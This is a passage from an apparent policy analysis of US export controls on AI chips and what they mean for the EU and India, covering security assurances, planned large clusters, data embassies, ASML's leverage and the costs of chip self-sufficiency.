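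Planned European funding also falls short of the $40 billion. CEPA's *What the US-EU $40 Billion Chip Deal Means* puts that funding, for AI supercomputers and gigafactories, at about $26 billion, much of it for buildings and operations. The statement sets a 2028 deadline for energy purchases but none for the chips, and it does not name the buyers. The Commission cannot order Deutsche Telekom or Mistral to buy Nvidia's chips, though it could count purchases they already planned toward the $40 billion.

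The American promise to facilitate chip exports is also odd, because by August 2025 BIS was no longer enforcing the framework and there was little to facilitate. The promise would matter if restrictions returned, and by then the EU would have changed its rules to match American ones. CEPA expects alignment to bring approvals for particular sites, perhaps with inspections and regular reports, and worries that this would in effect restore the old tiers. That worry seems justified, because a country with experienced inspectors and well-guarded sites would probably get its approvals first.

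### Who can give a promise for Europe

A government assurance about chips involves both trade policy and national security. India's central government can give a single assurance for the whole country. In the EU, the Union has exclusive power over trade policy, while the Treaty on European Union leaves national security as "the sole responsibility of each Member State".

The EU and its member states already share control over exports. EU law sets a common list of civilian goods with military uses, but national authorities grant or refuse the export licences. The EU could therefore pass a law requiring data centres to check their customers, or controlling exports of advanced chips from the Union. But it has no police force to search a data centre in Warsaw and no intelligence service to vet the staff. Poland would have to promise the searches and vetting, and would also decide whether to let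 American officials in.

A promise against retransfer is especially hard for an EU country to keep. Washington might ask Portugal to guarantee that chips stay in Sines, but Portugal has no customs officers on the Spanish border to stop a lorry, and a general ban on sending servers to another EU country would conflict with the single market. The promise would be easier to keep if it covered the whole EU and operators reported where their chips were.

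The obvious legal form is an agreement signed by both the EU and its members. Such agreements can take many years to complete. At the end of 2025, several national parliaments had still not ratified the EU's trade agreement with Canada, signed in 2016. Separate deals between Washington and individual capitals would be faster, but they would bring back the unequal treatment that Poland complained about.

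Nuclear trade offers a better precedent. Euratom, the European atomic energy community, signed a cooperation agreement with the United States in 1995 on behalf of all its members. It could do this because it has its own inspectors, who check civil nuclear material across the Union. A European inspectorate for AI chips could play the same role, and host governments might accept its visits more easily than American ones. The inspectorate would need a new EU law and considerable trust from governments that guard their security powers closely.

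### The largest planned clusters

By late 2026, several projects in Europe and India were large enough to be the kind the withdrawn draft rule was meant to address. Most developers announce a site's electrical power instead of its number of chips. A one-gigawatt site could hold 300,000 to 440,000 chips, according to the Israeli estimates. The table lists announced plans, which are often much larger than what gets built.

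| Project and owner | Announced size | Stage | More than 200,000 chips under one owner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campus at Fouju, near Paris (MGX, Bpifrance, Mistral AI and Nvidia) | 1.4 gigawatts | Announced May 2025, with operations planned from 2028 | Possibly, if the joint venture owns the chips as well as the site |
| Start Campus, Sines, Portugal | 1.2 gigawatts | Under construction in 2025 | Probably not, because tenants bring their own chips |
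| Nscale, for Microsoft | About 100,000 GB300s in Norway, Britain and Portugal | Contract announced October 2025 | No |
| EU gigafactories (public-private consortia) | Up to five, with about 100,000 chips each | No awards by the end of 2025 | No, unless one consortium won several in one country |
| Google, Visakhapatnam, India | 1 gigawatt at first | Announced October 2025, with investment through 2030 | Yes at full size, if Google owns the chips |
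| Reliance, Jamnagar, India | Several gigawatts | First 120 megawatts planned for the second half of 2026 | Yes at full size |
| Tata Consultancy Services, India, with OpenAI as a customer | 100 megawatts, rising to 1 gigawatt | Announced February 2026 | Only near full size, if it owns the chips |

The two clearest candidates are in India. Under Bloomberg's account of the draft, American ownership would not have exempted Google's cluster in Visakhapatnam from the requirement that India's government give security assurances. Whether the cluster would have needed them depends partly on how officials would have converted Google's own AI chips into GB300s.

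Ownership is more divided in Europe, where developers often own the land and the power connection and rent space to cloud companies. That division would have kept most sites below the top band.

Public computing is much smaller. India's shared national pool, which start-ups and researchers can use, passed 34,000 GPUs in May 2025, according to the Ministry of Electronics & IT's *India's Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025). Private companies will own most of the very large clusters, so governments that give assurances will usually be vouching for machines they do not own.

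### The March 2026 draft and the tax threat

The Commerce Department withdrew its draft eight days after Bloomberg revealed it, which left governments little time to respond. Much of the published criticism came from the trade press and analysts. Capacity's *Washington* (2026) observed that governments had committed hundreds of billions of dollars to "sovereign" AI, often to reduce their dependence on foreign platforms, and would have needed American approval before construction could begin. Fudan University raised the concern that if the exemption for orders under 1,000 chips had required technology that reports a chip's location, even a European research institute would have come under American monitoring.

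The draft would at least have ended the division that Poland objected to, because every country, including France and Portugal, would have faced the same licence requirement.

An earlier threat to restrict chip exports worried Brussels more directly. Some European countries levy *digital services taxes* on the revenue of large online companies, most of them American. On 25 August 2025, four days after the joint statement, President Trump threatened tariffs and "Export restrictions on our Highly Protected Technology and Chips" against countries that kept such taxes or digital rules he considered discriminatory (Washington Examiner's *Trump threatens additional tariffs on countries imposing digital taxes*). A Commission spokeswoman answered that the EU had a "sovereign right" to regulate economic activity on its territory (Bloomberg Government's *EU Defends Digital Taxes After Trump Calls Them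 Unfair on US* (2025)). India was less exposed because it had abolished its levy on online advertising that April.

Under the threat, a European country could have lost its chip supply for taxing Google, a reason unrelated to smuggling or China, even if it had kept every chip secure. Turkey similarly lost access to the F-35 because it bought a Russian missile system.

### European laws and home-grown chips

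In June 2026 the European Commission proposed laws to reduce the EU's dependence on American and Asian technology. The proposals would favour European companies in the most sensitive public contracts for cloud computing and AI, according to AFP's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk' after US AI order* (2026). The European Parliament and the member states still had to agree to them. By the EU's figures, foreign companies supply more than 80% of its digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property.

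Such a law can change who operates a ministry's servers and therefore which country's courts can demand the ministry's data. It doesn't make the supply of chips more secure, because a French cloud company buys them from Nvidia just as Microsoft does. It could put that supply at risk, because Trump's threat covered laws and regulations as well as taxes.

Days after the Commission presented its package, the US Commerce Department ordered the American developer Anthropic to suspend two of its most powerful AI models for national security reasons, and the company cut access. A country can own a large cluster and still lose access to the best models to run on it. European models would reduce this risk, and so would open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep.

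The Commission also wants Europe to make more of its own AI chips. According to SEMI Europe's *June EU Policy Brief* (2026), the proposed Chips Act 2.0 would support their design and production, while the Cloud and AI Development Act is meant to create demand for them. Europe is starting from a low base: its first exascale supercomputer, JUPITER in Germany, relies on about 24,000 Nvidia processors. Its designers also planned a section using Rhea1, a general-purpose European processor, but that chip ran years late and is made in Taiwan.

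India's electronics minister has spoken of an Indian graphics processor by 2029, according to Takshashila Institution's *The AI Diffusion Framework Was Repealed. What Does This Mean For India?* (2025). It will have to compete with Nvidia chips three generations newer than today's. A modest domestic chip could still run trained models for public services, which takes less computing than training them. That would protect essential services from a sudden cut in supply, but it would not let India train leading models without American hardware.

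### Chinese chips

Experts quoted in Polskie Radio's *Polish AI ambitions threatened by U.S. chip export limits* (2025) shared the widespread fear that the 2025 limits would push buyers towards Chinese suppliers. But in May 2025, when it dropped the framework, BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could violate American export law. BIS presumes that Huawei had the chips made with American technology and without the required licence, and General Prohibition 10 bars anyone from dealing in goods they know to be involved in a violation. A European bank or an Indian conglomerate with American business would take a serious risk by using the chips.

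Chinese chips are also much weaker than Nvidia's, and China needs most of them at home. Indian and Chinese troops fought on their border as recently as 2020, and the EU is preparing new trade measures against Beijing. For both India and the EU, depending on Chinese chips would be worse than depending on American ones. American negotiators know this, so threatening to switch gives India and the EU little bargaining power.

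### Data embassies

A *data embassy* is a data centre, or part of one, that a state keeps in another country under an agreement protecting it from the host's police and courts. Estonia and Luxembourg agreed to set up the first in 2017, so that copies of Estonia's essential records would survive an attack or occupation. In 2023, India's finance minister offered to host other countries' data embassies in GIFT City, a financial centre in Gujarat.

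This arrangement gives a state legal control over data held outside its borders, but not over the hardware, because American export law applies to a server in Luxembourg regardless of who has immunity there. Estonia and Luxembourg were both in Tier 2 in 2025, and their agreement would not have increased either country's chip quota.

A data embassy at a very large cluster could obstruct American checks. Suppose India let a Gulf ministry keep a protected room inside a data centre at Jamnagar. Indian officials could no longer enter it freely, so they could not assure Washington that nobody was misusing the chips inside. The three governments would have to agree on inspections before any servers arrived. Data embassies are therefore best suited to keeping a modest amount of vital data safe, as Estonia's does.

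### Bargaining together

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the factories that produce Nvidia's designs depend on them. In late 2026 Congress was considering the MATCH Act, which would force ASML to follow American controls on sales to China. Reiners (2026), in *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe*, estimates that China provides about a fifth of ASML's revenue and warns that Beijing might retaliate against Europe if the company stopped servicing machines in China.

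On 30 November, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed Dutch opposition to the bill at a meeting of EU trade ministers. "Controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed," Šefčovič said afterwards, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). The six countries took the same position even though only Portugal had been in Tier 2 in 2025.

ASML gives Europe some influence, but Europe would struggle to use it as a threat. If the EU withheld machines or spare parts, it would reduce the supply of the chips it wants to buy. ASML also depends on American components, including light sources made in California, so Washington could respond by stopping its production. Europe would most likely use ASML in a trade, tightening some controls on China in return for a firm promise about chips. The 2025 joint statement would have been a good place to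 include such a trade.

India signed the San Francisco Declaration, according to The Hitavada's *Ahead of QUAD* (2026). No EU state signed. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported that European governments had objected to vague definitions, to the American term "superintelligence" and to possible limits on their freedom to regulate. India gained goodwill by signing, but signing did not keep Singapore off the licence list. BIS added it the next day.

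### The cost of self-sufficiency

The main arguments against self-sufficiency are cost and time. Under its first Chips Act, the EU aimed to raise Europe's share of world chip production to 20% by 2030. In 2025 the European Court of Auditors called that very unlikely and cited a Commission forecast of 11.7%. Those figures cover chips of every kind, and advanced AI chips are among the hardest to make. A country that insisted on using only its own AI chips would pay more for slower hardware, and its companies would compete with foreign rivals that used better chips.

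DIGITALEUROPE (2025), an industry association, argues that Europe and the United States already depend on each other for competitiveness and security, and should treat this as a strength. Takshashila Institution thought the Indian government should reconsider spending public money on its own stock of chips, because Indian companies could buy all they needed once the framework was gone.

This is persuasive if the supplier is reliable. The United States has not always been reliable for India, which waited two years for a smaller Cray supercomputer than it wanted and lost the American fuel promised for its Tarapur nuclear plant. American policy on AI chips has also changed several times since January 2025, and European buyers could not have predicted most of the changes. This unpredictability raises costs even when the chips arrive, because banks charge more to finance a data centre that might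 stand empty.

Full independence would still be a poor answer to that risk. Installed chips keep working for years after deliveries stop, so a government has time to adjust if it can already run its hospitals, tax system and defence ministry on machines operated by a local company, with its own copies of the models. That takes thousands of chips, which most European countries and India could afford. The clusters of several hundred thousand chips would still be exposed to US government decisions.
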